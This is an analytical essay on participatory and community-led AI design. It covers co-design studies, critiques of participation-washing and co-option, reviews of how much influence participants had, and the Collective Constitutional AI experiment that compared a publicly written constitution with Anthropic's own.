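Himmelreich's conditions lead to different conclusions for different systems. The table compares the results for an optional chat assistant and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate benefits.

| Condition | Optional chat assistant | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Users can close it | Claimants must accept the agency's decision or appeal |
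| Pervasive impact | Usually limited to the advice it gives | A refusal can cost a household its rent |
| Cooperative scheme | None | Taxpayers fund support that any of them may need |

The assistant meets none of the conditions, so its designers could consult users and keep the final decision without wronging them. They would still have a practical reason to share more of that decision. The groups that wrote constitutions with the Collective Intelligence Project were free to ignore the resulting chatbots and mostly did, which wasted everybody's work. Being free to leave is also worth less to people with poor alternatives. A parolee who stops using the Second Life chatbot may be left with only a therapist who could report to the parole agent.

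An optional service can become harder to refuse without any change to its software. Mothers can ignore texts from PROMPTS, but the service carries the county government's name, which helps them trust it. If a county began to rely on PROMPTS in place of nurses, mothers would have a stronger claim to share in its design.

The benefits tool meets all three conditions. Himmelreich can still say that the coercion and the cooperative scheme come from the agency, and that the legislature and the courts already have authority over both. He would improve the administration, while Maas and Moreno Inglés would give the claimants' representatives a share in the decision. Neither position gives the final decision to the supplier's engineers. If an engineer sets the threshold for suspicion and no official reviews it, then by Himmelreich's standard the administration is undemocratic, and by Maas and Moreno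 Inglés's standard the claimants are at the mercy of someone else's will.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case for anyone who relies on existing institutions. From 2015, the government averaged people's yearly income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, using an automated method far simpler than current AI. It demanded repayment of benefits from many people who owed nothing. The responsible department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, and recipients complained publicly from early 2017, but the government kept using it until late 2019. Officials could have prevented the scheme by following their own lawyers' advice, as Himmelreich's remedy would require. A panel of recipients could have identified the false debts within weeks, but it would have needed the power to halt the scheme, because the government continued it despite public complaints.

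## The view that values and knowledge are worked out jointly

Some researchers argue that people often cannot list their values in advance, that designers do not know which facts about a community matter, and that both find out by making something together. On this view, nobody can say before the process begins whose values a system should follow, because those values are not yet definite. Advocates of community control and defenders of designer control, by contrast, both tend to assume that the community already knows what it wants.

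The Second Life chatbot gives this view some support. Community members asked for awareness of how dealings with parole officers work, but they could hardly have said whether that meant a warning in every answer until they had read some answers. Yet they had wanted to stay out of prison long before the chatbot existed. The view is therefore more plausible as a claim about how a value applies to a particular system than as a claim about the value itself.

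### Noticing a value when something goes wrong

Knowledge is tacit when people use it reliably but cannot fully put it into words. A native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, argue that professional standards are tacit in the same way. An editor may see at once that a paragraph is unacceptable but, when asked to explain the standard in the abstract, will probably recite official policy or rationalise a personal habit.

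Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. In late 2025, four senior editors discussed the project in a first workshop. They thought the prototype's formal tone was wrong for young readers, but the discussion produced nothing precise enough for the developers to use.

In a second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers asked four editors, three of them from the first group, to each choose and correct three of 20 real answers from the prototype. One editor objected to an answer about a form of neurodivergence. Nothing in it was false, but readers needed more context to keep it from reinforcing a prejudice. Another answer, to a question about train departures, gave the geography and history of the stations before the relevant point, that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. The group turned the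 corrections into a list of values and rules.

The researchers then showed the editors four answers designed to provoke them. A language model had written the answers in the voices of a plain factual assistant, a popular-science storyteller, a companion for middle-school pupils and a social media personality who used emojis. The editors did not object to the information, but they disliked the tone, especially where the answers addressed the reader directly. Style had come up in both earlier discussions, but nobody had raised this objection. The finished standard has five values and twelve rules, which include opening with a summary, avoiding figurative language and not addressing the reader. The developers dropped the conversational format they had been pursuing and switched to impersonal answers in the third person.

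Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, also looked for values in moments when an answer felt wrong. They recruited 12 people from different academic disciplines, gave them a diary for recording such moments while using chatbots for research, and held the first of four workshops two weeks later. One participant had asked how to protect people in a study from distress. The chatbot replied that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis did not fit the study's "lived experience" approach. Another had asked in general terms for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material.

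The participants worked back from these entries to what had been at stake, and named values ranging from scientific integrity to human care. People complained of invented sources, overconfident answers and wasted time, and few of the entries described a moral violation in the abstract. One group found that its values conflicted, because it wanted both reliable results and less use of energy-hungry models.

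Many participants struggled to connect a bad answer to a value. Arzberger and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of alignment, but some complaints about bad answers may not reflect a deeper value. The participants also sketched controls for future chatbots, such as a world map showing where an answer's material came from. Nobody built these controls, so the study is evidence about how people find and describe values, but not about whether a system could follow them.

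### What each side learns

In participatory design, "mutual learning" means the two-way teaching between designers and users that began in the Scandinavian workplace projects. As Elmqvist and colleagues describe it, the two groups start from existing practice and then reflect on it together by considering possible futures. At the encyclopedia, the developers learned why a chatty answer could damage readers' trust, and the editors, who would have learned very little from an ordinary survey, saw what a model produces when told to be lively.

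Mawasi, Penuel and colleagues (2023), in *They were learning from us as we were learning from them*, tried to arrange such an exchange among people with very unequal expertise. Eight educators and five school students helped plan a teaching unit about AI. The facilitators had only a basic understanding of AI, so they invited early-career AI researchers to explain it. Students who played video games could in turn explain how gaming communities moderate comments, a task that often involves AI. The facilitators were open about one of their own values, that the unit should deal with algorithmic injustice, and they asked participants to annotate and criticise the proposed learning goals.

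More often, one side controls what the other learns. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 "participation brokers", people who recruit participants for machine learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. The brokers learned from participants' experience, but they also decided what participants learned about machine learning. One broker taught contributors why a dataset needed photographs of objects in different places and lighting. That lesson helps people supply good data but not judge whether the project deserves their time.

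### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, gives designers a more systematic way to look for values. It consists of three kinds of investigation:

- A *conceptual* investigation asks whom a system affects, including people who never use it, which values are at stake and what those values mean.
- An *empirical* investigation studies the people concerned, including what they do, what they care about and how they respond to a design.
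- A *technical* investigation examines how features of the technology support or obstruct those values, and how designers could change them.

Designers are supposed to move back and forth among conceptual, empirical and technical work. For *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) presented residents of Los Angeles County with a wildfire app that would estimate a home's fire risk partly from the resident's own photographs. For this app, the conceptual work would include deciding whether privacy covers keeping the estimate from the resident's insurer. The empirical work would include asking residents whether they would share it with an insurer. The technical work would include finding out what a photograph cannot show, such as the wind.

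Value sensitive design allows designers to name values at the start and then study them. Arzberger and colleagues gave participants no list of values, because a list might suggest values they would not have raised themselves. Someone handed a card marked "privacy" will probably agree that privacy matters. But thinking about values in advance can protect people who do not take part in the design. Several of the participation brokers found it hard to involve people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as patients whose doctors rely on a diagnostic tool. A conceptual investigation would at least identify those patients as people the designers should consider.

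### Kinds of community knowledge and what gets lost

Communities know local facts and what it is like to live in their situation, and they can judge what counts as an error. Designers can build each kind of knowledge into a system, but each loses something when they convert it into a label or a rule.

Hosseini and colleagues collected local facts before anyone had built a model. They surveyed 30 residents, seven of whom also attended a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025, while the others watched recorded material. All saw eight sample screens, which included an invented risk score of 72 out of 100. At the town hall, residents named dangers that the presentation had not covered, such as vacant lots, neighbours who neglect their property and eucalyptus trees. One had heard that the trees generate oil as they burn. The warning was sound, but the designers would need to check the explanation,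 because the leaves already contain flammable oil before they burn.

A developer could label each property in the data that has a eucalyptus, but the label would not record whether the tree stands upwind of the house, who owns it or whether the resident can have it removed.

Of the 29 people who answered a question about what might stop them from following the app's advice, 19 chose cost and 11 chose restrictions on what they could do to the property. Hosseini and colleagues therefore required the app to show the cost of each measure and the permission it needs, and to adapt its advice to owners and renters. If the app records only that someone rents, it can take into account that they cannot replace the roof, but it misses what a tenant knows from lived experience, such as the fear of losing the flat if they ask the landlord to do it.

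People usually judge a model's errors through evaluation, by testing it or rating its answers. In *AI for Abolition?* (2025), Wang, Epps and colleagues describe an evaluation for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice brings together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, to repair the harm instead of punishing it. Transformative justice also addresses the social conditions behind the harm. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners and then invited them to a "dreaming session". Six came, checked the findings, heard a short introduction to AI and imagined technology that might help them mediate a fictional conflict.

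The researchers drew six principles from this work and rewrote them as 12 questions about a model's output. Raters are to score each of the model's answers from one to five on these questions and mark the passages that support the score. The table lists four of the principles with some of their questions.

| Principle | What raters look for in an answer |
|---|---|
| Violence creates more violence | It avoids words such as "punishment", "should" and "shame" |
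| What we do to each other, we do to ourselves | It acknowledges that the people involved are interconnected |
| We can't spread what we don't practise | It encourages practitioners to reflect on their own bias and limits |
| Existing laws or rules will sometimes be obstacles | It recognises when official channels make harm worse |

A chatbot could avoid the word "should" and still press a victim to forgive. It could also lose marks for repeating what a participant said about feeling shame. The marked passages would let someone spot these mistakes, which a score alone would hide. But Wang and colleagues plan to treat domain experts' ratings as "ground truth", which could conceal disagreements among practitioners. They had not tested any models when they published, so nobody knows whether higher scores correspond to better advice.

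*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* reports that people helping to label data became frustrated when the discussion narrowed to the formats a model required and no longer covered their own problems. The brokers decided which labels existed, so participants could influence only which of those labels an item received.

### Tracing a remark to a requirement

Hosseini and colleagues tried to make such losses visible with an AI Value Map. Each of its nine rows lists what residents said, the design requirements that follow from it, and what may go wrong if designers ignore them. For example, 18 of the 28 people who answered a question about concerns chose privacy or data security, and one wrote about the app "selling my info to insurance companies". Other residents hoped the app would help them keep their insurance. The resulting requirements keep the app separate from insurers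 by default but let residents export their own records.

The map also shows where a request changed when it became a requirement. Town hall participants wanted the assessment to account for wind. The corresponding requirement is that the app provide current local information and make clear that the assessment from photographs leaves out changing conditions. That may be the honest solution, but it would not improve the score as residents had asked.

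The research team wrote the requirements and has left refining them with residents to later work. None of the 30 respondents lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, where the fires of January 2025 did some of their worst damage, and only three lived in nearby Pasadena. Even a careful record of what happened to the evidence cannot supply the knowledge of people the team did not reach.

### When the designers' examples shape the answers

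If values form during the process, the designers' questions, examples and prototypes help to form them. In Los Angeles, residents' written comments on the sample screens were most often about how to interpret the risk score. Nobody would have come to a meeting about wildfires asking what 72 out of 100 meant, because the designers had made up that number. Likewise, the survey supplied a list of concerns that included privacy. Many residents shared that concern when they saw it, although the comment about insurers suggests that some would have raised it anyway.

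Arzberger and colleagues chose not to give participants a list of values, but did give them a set of images and a kit of buttons, sliders and displays. Several participants then proposed sliders and displays. A demonstration at the start of a project can have a larger effect than these materials. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* points out that showing people a model while they are still defining their problem may rule out the option of not using machine learning.

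The editors in the encyclopedia workshops first worried that the chatbot was too formal for young readers, but after seeing exaggerated examples with emojis, they settled on a rather formal standard. The examples may have revealed a standard the editors had always held. They may instead have made the editors more conservative than realistic examples would have, in which case four extremely stuffy answers might have led to different rules.

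This makes it hard to apply the counterfactual test, which is whether different wishes would have produced a different system. The encyclopedia's chatbot seems to pass, because the editors rejected a conversational format and the developers changed it. But if the researchers' examples created the objection, the researchers shaped the wishes that the system was changed to meet. The test works only if those wishes could have been different while the designers' materials stayed the same.

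Whether this is a serious problem depends on whether people held the values before the workshop or formed them during it, a distinction that supporters of the joint view tend to blur. If people already held the values tacitly, researchers can compare the result with what those people did earlier. The encyclopedia has an archive of edited articles and a style guide, and the new standard came out closer to the requirements for ordinary articles than Enni and colleagues had expected. This is good evidence that the editors were describing a standard they already held. Researchers have no comparable archive of how a parolee would like a chatbot to talk about loneliness.

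Where no earlier practice exists, researchers could show different prototypes to similar groups and compare the values that emerge. None of the four studies did this. Arzberger and colleagues did nearly the reverse, giving the same kit to four groups from different disciplines. One group concentrated on reliability, another on care for vulnerable people and another on sustainability. Some participants treated giving up on the model as a legitimate response. The materials evidently let participants differ, though 12 people are too few to show how much.

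### How far designers can correct for their influence

Supporters of the joint view accept that designers influence participants, and they recommend several safeguards. One is reflexivity, in which designers examine and disclose their assumptions. Arzberger and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their academic training may make them less sensitive to values expressed in non-academic ways. Readers learn from such a statement that there is a possible bias, but not which findings it affected. The makeup of the team probably matters more. Three of the four researchers behind *AI for Abolition?* had taken part in restorative or transformative justice processes, and they might notice a loaded question before anyone asked it.

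Using several prototypes helps if they differ in the respect that matters. The four provocative answers at the encyclopedia differed in tone, so the researchers learned a good deal about that, but they could not learn whether the editors would have preferred a better search page to a chatbot. The eight screens in Los Angeles all belonged to one app. Cost was the main obstacle to acting on the app's advice, so some residents might have chosen a grant for clearing brush if the researchers had included that option.

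The most useful safeguard is to find out what people think before showing them anything, and then to record what changes. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a co-design study, educators explained how they already worked before they saw the researchers' example, and then altered its functions or invented new ones. The researchers tracked when each idea appeared, so they could separate the educators' initial concerns from their responses to the example. One can apply the counterfactual test to an initial concern by asking whether the design changed to meet it.

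But the timing of an idea does not prove where it came from. The editors' dislike of chatty answers came up late but probably wasn't new, while an idea raised in the first minute may come from an advertisement for ChatGPT. People can also adopt a system's view as their own, so their answers at the end don't prove where an idea came from either. Records would be more informative if they included the requests that designers turned down and the reasons. The AI Value Map lists the requirements that followed from residents' remarks but has no column for refusals.

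No process could produce wishes free of outside influence. One of the restorative justice practitioners wanted AI to produce statistics because funders would ask for them, and made clear that this was a concession to the "weird capitalist non-profit place" in which the practitioners work. That wish didn't come from a designer, and it hardly came from the principles of restorative justice either. It would be unreasonable to reject a co-designed system merely because designers influenced what people wanted, but participants need to be able to see that influence and change their minds while the design can still change.

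Community members also need to be able to refuse at the start. A designer who believes that values emerge only through the process could treat a community's firm "no" as provisional and invite its members to another workshop. Joint work gives designers no authority to do that. Te Hiku's refusal, for example, rested on a settled view of who should benefit from Māori recordings, and it was valid without a prototype.

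The encyclopedia's editors had no such power. The project had fixed the chatbot's scope before the workshops, and management owns the chatbot and can override or quietly neglect the new standard. Enni and colleagues say the editors had influence but not power, and propose making them formal co-owners and requiring an editorial process before anyone can override the standard. Management cares more than the editors do about reaching young and less educated readers, who took no part in the workshops. A dispute over the chatbot's tone is therefore likely, and management would win it under the current arrangement.

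## The view that participation mostly serves those who organise it

The encyclopedia's managers gained a detailed standard from the editors' workshops and kept the power to ignore it. Sceptics think that in most participatory AI projects, organisers similarly get cheap labour, a better product and a claim to public support, while participants get little say over anything important. This differs from Himmelreich's objection that advocates of participation demand too much.

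In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned the field against "participation-washing", or presenting a project as participatory when participants had little or no influence on it. They were responding to a workshop call for more democratic and participatory machine learning. They thought the goal honourable but pointed out that other fields had already tried participation, often with bad results. In international development, for example, agencies had used it to overcome local resistance to their schemes.

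### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues say that people participate *as work* when their labour makes a system function, whether or not they know it. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that researchers used to train image recognition software, depended on hundreds of thousands of people who had put photographs online and on workers who labelled them. People who pick out photographs to prove to a website that they are human may be doing the same kind of work. Much of this labour is unpaid, and people often haven't agreed to do it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who accept.

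In participation *as consultation*, designers ask people for their views at particular moments, such as in a workshop or a hackathon, without committing to involve them afterwards. Some cities require such workshops before approving a building project, and these can then become a formality.

Participation *as justice* requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, with frequent contact and shared knowledge. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, writing that it "appears impossible" to design genuinely just products given how commercial machine learning works. They support this broad claim with a general argument about capitalism and do not examine particular companies.

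They also argue that a software company profits most when its product spreads to new places at little extra cost. Consulting people may be worth the money while the company develops the product for its first users, but consulting everyone in each new place would use up the savings. FarmerChat, which needed a glossary for Bhojpuri speakers, would presumably need another for the next dialect. The problem is smaller for a system that serves only one community. The Second Life chatbot, for instance, doesn't need to spread beyond people with experience of prison and parole, although the company behind its base model wants to reach everyone.

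### Co-option and its colonial precedent

Even a process that participants run themselves can benefit somebody else. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, call this co-option and trace it to the British Empire. Under the "Dual Mandate" policy of the 1920s, British administrators in tropical Africa governed through local chiefs. Local people received colonial rules from authorities they already recognised, and the empire could claim that Africans were taking part in their own government.

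The comparison with colonial rule has limits, since colonial subjects faced force and people can leave a design workshop. But AI companies also work through intermediaries whom people trust. If a respected charity recruits its members for a company's project, some may accept the resulting system because the charity was involved.

Birhane and colleagues find a risk of co-option in Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who work on translation software for African languages. Participants had unusual control for an AI project. They needed no qualifications to join, moved freely between roles, and voted on meeting agendas. They produced tests of how well software translates English into 39 African languages. But because they shared their data, a company with far more computing power could build a product from it and keep the profits. The company would arrive after the shared process had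 ended, so this would differ from capture by the designers. Te Hiku avoided the danger by keeping its Māori-language recordings closed, though a network that did the same would shut out small research groups that could use its data well.

*Power to the People?* has seven authors. Six worked at DeepMind or Google, and the seventh, Abeba Birhane, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, so their warning is hard to dismiss as hostility to the industry. They also argue that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic government, an inconvenient conclusion for their employers. Their main practical proposal is milder. It is a list of questions for project teams to ask themselves, including whether participants can challenge the product's existence, but a company that disliked the answers could continue anyway.

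Birhane and colleagues want more participation. They are most hopeful about projects that a community organises around its own needs and can abandon. They say such projects are rare in AI, where researchers value efficiency, accuracy and novelty and have little patience for a slow process that may produce no software.

### How much participants could change

The sceptics' case depends on what usually happens in participatory projects, and Delgado and colleagues provide the most detailed count. They examined 80 research papers, published by 2023, describing participatory work on AI systems. In 52 of the projects, one stated aim was to bring the system closer to people's preferences or values. The table shows what participants were able to do.

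| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68, the team elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those teams engaged people only once. Someone who meets the designers once can tell them what matters but can't object later to how they interpreted it. None of the teams involved participants early on in discussing how the participation should work.

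The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Delgado and colleagues selected papers about designing AI systems, so a team that dropped AI because a community objected would probably have had no paper to include. This problem affects the figure of eight for scope and purpose less, since a community can change what an AI system is for without getting rid of it.

A later review of 37 projects, *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding about who chooses the participants. Researchers or other AI practitioners most often did the recruiting, and they tended to recruit future users of the system or people who would label data for it. Kim and colleagues picked the projects to cover a variety of methods, so their counts do not show how common each practice is.

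Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on projects in their sample. Industry researchers described targets that senior managers had set, and one said that defending participants' interests meant having to "fight more with management". Another had to include a project's sponsors. Academics needed to publish quickly, fund students and meet tenure requirements, which left little time to build relationships. In the public sector, the law sometimes determined who could take part. Children affected by one system had no say because they could not legally make decisions.

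Some interviewees felt guilty about the result. One team had started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. Many of the researchers had wanted to share more power but felt unable to, which suggests that participation can serve its organisers without anyone planning it. But researchers have a reason to blame their employers, and Delgado and colleagues did not interview the participants, who might have described the same projects differently.

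The counts show that participants seldom influenced the main decisions, but not who benefited. A blind person who spends an hour testing an interface may have no influence on the model and still get an app that works with a screen reader. To show that participation *mostly* serves the organisers, researchers would have to compare what each side gained, and neither the counts nor the interviews include that comparison.

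### Why the 2026 atlas looks so different

A newer collection seems to show participants having a much larger role. Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 projects in *Voices in the Loop* and classified 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. A project could count under several stages.

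The atlas contains few examples of weak participation partly because of how Mushkani built it, so the difference between the two collections is not evidence of progress since 2023. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for papers that reported using participatory methods. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. If a team asked patients which of two screens they preferred and changed nothing else, Delgado and colleagues could have counted the project, but Mushkani would probably have left it out as user testing.

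The dates also overlap, since projects in the atlas began as early as 2006 and many were under way when Delgado and colleagues were collecting their papers. Identifying a trend would require applying the same rule for choosing projects to an earlier and a later period. Kim and colleagues, who chose projects in yet another way, found that most participation came during dataset development or after a system's release.

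The atlas also doesn't cover every project. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and almost half of the projects are in North America or Europe. A village cooperative that keeps its records on paper, or an activist group that avoids publicity for its own safety, would be hard to find. Mushkani marks 24 entries as borderline cases that need further review.

A sceptic would add that the information comes from public documents, many of which the organisers presumably wrote. Organisers who involved residents properly would say that residents defined the problem, but so would organisers engaged in participation-washing. Mushkani does not certify the quality of any project, and lets outsiders dispute an entry or attach criticism to it. The atlas is still useful evidence that AI projects can do more than consult people, because at least some of the 39 projects described as community-led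 probably are, as Te Hiku's work suggests.

### What designers settle before people arrive

Timing largely explains why, in the sceptics' view, participation changes so little even when everyone means well. Participants cannot affect decisions that designers have already made and will not reopen. Data & Society (2023), a research institute in New York, observes that users of AI systems rarely get a say until it is too late to make substantial changes to the model or its data.

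Suppose a county buys software to score reports of child neglect and then invites parents to discuss how caseworkers should see the score. The parents prefer a written explanation to a number, and the supplier agrees. Their preference changed the display, but the county would have ended up with the same software even if they had wanted no score at all. A report covering only the decisions open to the parents would describe a complete success.

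The test therefore has to be applied separately to each important decision, including those that designers never put to the participants. It has to cover when each decision was made and whether anyone would have reopened it. The community may have earlier influenced some decisions that look closed, for instance if parents' complaints about an older system led the county to ask for certain features. Others turn out to be open, as the conversational format of the encyclopedia's chatbot did.

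Designers can also make decisions after the participants have left. For *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) ran two workshops, with eight members of the public in the first and six in the second, who invented AI agents and modelled them with Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, charities and AI research judged whether the agents were feasible and suggested improvements. Each workshop had new participants, so nobody from the first two could respond if an expert misunderstood an idea or dismissed it as impossible. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and would prefer to keep the same people involved throughout.

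Participants may also accept limits on a design because they cannot imagine alternatives. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that helping to design an AI system reinforces the belief that AI is necessary, even when participants criticise existing systems. He wants design sessions to include solutions without AI. This would make the results easier to interpret, because a group that chose AI over a realistic alternative would have shown a preference for it.

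### Objections that do not fit the form

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers a further explanation, which is that public agencies record participation in forms that officials can process, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. A complaint that the text is too small fits easily into such a record, and somebody can fix the problem. A statement that the police should not have the system at all fits no category, and may be recorded as "concern about privacy". The paper calls this the "legibility trap", borrowing the idea from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify social life to administer it.

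One study examined 22 documents from three American cases. It concludes that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect, procurement and design decisions had settled the main issues before community engagement began. In Detroit, where police used facial recognition alongside a network of cameras, the city documented a full participation process, but the study concludes that it changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the technology for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

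The view that participation mostly serves its organisers may be too harsh a verdict on Detroit. In 2019, after public protests, the city's police commissioners banned the use of facial recognition on live video and limited its other uses to serious crimes. This fell short of the complete ban some opponents wanted. It is hard to tell from documents alone whether the protests or the official process caused the changes.

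Pandey and Saxena find a partial escape from the trap in Oakland, California, where an ordinance requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before an agency acquires it. Residents can therefore object while the council can still refuse. Mushkani likewise argues that participation has to begin when a city commissions and buys a system. However, Oakland's ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies, and the campaigners who had fought for the law immediately saw how agencies could use the exception to avoid scrutiny.

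The Oakland case complicates the proposal to give participation legal "teeth", which Maas and Moreno Inglés favour. Pandey and Saxena expect that agencies required by law to involve people would use the same attendance figures and coded comments to prove that they complied. They think participation worked in the early Scandinavian projects because trade unions had power of their own and could hold an employer to an agreement.

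This is a plausible account of how objections get lost, but the evidence for it is limited. Pandey and Saxena picked the three cases to illustrate different versions of the trap, so the cases cannot show how often it occurs. They also say that Oakland's partial success doesn't count against their theory, because it reveals the conditions under which the trap moves elsewhere. It is difficult to know what would refute the theory if failure confirms it and even success only refines it. A good test would be to look for an agency that abandoned a system because residents objected through its ordinary consultation process, with no union, lawsuit or special ordinance behind them.

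### When limited participation is worth having

Several researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree with this as a general claim, warning that participation can exploit people, strengthen those who already dominate a community or replace something more meaningful.

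Whether participation mostly serves its organisers depends on what would have happened without it. If a team was going to release an app anyway, two hours with deaf users may reveal that it relies on a sound they cannot hear, and everyone is better off. But if residents are campaigning against police cameras and the city invites them to a series of evenings on where to put the cameras, attending leaves them less time to campaign and lets the city cite their attendance as evidence of support. Data & Society cites Alex Ahmed's warning that symbolic power of this kind can defuse dissent. The residents may do better to stay away unless the city agrees to discuss whether to have cameras at all.

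Even unglamorous work can serve a community if the community controls its purpose. At the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation in Chicago, community members labelled badly organised records of police violence, which helped turn them into a resource for holding police to account. The task was similar to labelling pictures for ImageNet, but these labels supported a goal that the labellers could share.

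Short consultations can also suit low-stakes decisions, such as choosing the colours of an optional recipe app. Sloane and colleagues accept them where a longer partnership isn't feasible or wanted, provided that the organisers design them for the particular setting. But interface choices aren't always minor, since they may determine whether a blind person can use the system at all. The fact that all 80 projects let participants shape the interface is therefore a weaker criticism of systems meant for disabled people than of software that scores benefit claims.

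Organisers of a modest consultation can avoid participation-washing by being honest about its limits. If they tell participants that the purpose and the model are settled and that only the layout is open, they have not misled anyone, and participants can decide whether the layout is worth their time. Participants still have no power over the rest, and may have good reason to complain about that.

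A similar reply applies to the low numbers for model training. Few people outside AI would know what to do at a training run, and a team that rents its base model isn't present at the original training either. Participants can have more influence by deciding what the system is for or what counts as a mistake. If parents insist that a reading test catch every mispronounced word, the developers may have to collect new recordings and retrain the model, even though no parent sees the code.

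For this to work, the parents' requirement must bind the developers. If the developers can release the test even after it has missed half of the mistakes, the parents' role in defining the problem has changed how the project is described but very little of the software. The 85 projects in the atlas that involved people in formulating the problem could include some where the requirements were binding and some where they were not. To tell which, one would have to look at what the developers did when a requirement became expensive to meet.

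## Whether a community's stated values survive into the system's behaviour

A written constitution makes it easier to check what developers did with participants' requests, because anyone can compare the approved sentences with the system's answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of the paid raters whose preferences often guide a chatbot's training. But a readable list may have little effect on the model. In two projects involving the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), values can be traced at least part of the way from a participant's sentence to a chatbot's answer.

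### From a public vote to a trained model

In 2023, CIP and Anthropic asked members of the American public for rules and trained a language model on the result, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. The models are long out of date, but the record of how they were made is still useful. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists the decisions made along the way, several of which could have changed the outcome.

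They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because they depended on a survey company's tracking tools. They admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The filter excluded people who had never thought about AI, though an AI system may affect some of them without their knowing.

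Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. To give the first participants examples, the researchers wrote 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think these examples made little difference, because 275 statements were eventually available. However, at least nine of the 21 reappear in the finished constitution, several almost word for word. Participants voted for them and might have proposed something similar anyway, but the researchers chose the wording.

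People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. But the statement also expresses a view about whether a chatbot should keep its users' secrets, an issue that people on parole would probably have felt strongly about.

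Next, the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the rates of agreement in the two opinion groups. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because training was more likely to work with a text of similar length. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70 and about what a statement would score if 85% of each group agreed with it. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore helped determine which popular statements were included.

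Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand. Ten statements about objectivity, for instance, became four principles. Merging kept an idea from gaining weight just because many people had typed it, but it may have hidden what participants cared about most. Anthropic's constitution had no such correction for repetition and uses the word "harmless" six times.

The training method needed instructions that begin "Choose the response that", so the researchers also had to reword every statement. They tried to change as little as possible, but small changes could matter. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". A moderator changed this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and the final principle was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This turned a ban on conduct into a comparison between two responses, based on how users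 would see them. Similarly, a statement that the AI should never provide misinformation became a preference for the response "least intended" to provide it, which a response containing an honest mistake would satisfy.

### What the training changed

In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to choose between possible answers, and its choices guide further training. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's 75 principles and another on Anthropic's constitution, and kept everything else the same. This comes unusually close to the counterfactual test, because any consistent difference between the models must come from the constitutions. However, the comparison cannot separate the public's influence on the text from the researchers' influence.

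Keeping everything else the same also limited what the public could change. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human ratings, in which participants had no say. Both were also trained on the same set of harmful requests, which nobody had adapted to the public's principles. A principle about being accessible to disabled people will have little effect if it rarely applies to those requests.

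The table compares the two models. Elo scores are ratings calculated from which of two models people preferred.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias test | Lower bias in all nine categories | Higher bias in all nine categories |

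Raters also compared how harmful the models were, giving scores of 0 for the public's model and 22 for the other. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the paper's table calls the measure "harmfulness" and its text "harmlessness", so it is unclear which model did better.

Bias fell especially sharply for disability, which Huang and colleagues connect to the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public's many principles about objectivity may explain more of the overall result, because the test's questions cannot be answered from the information given, and a model does well if it declines to guess.

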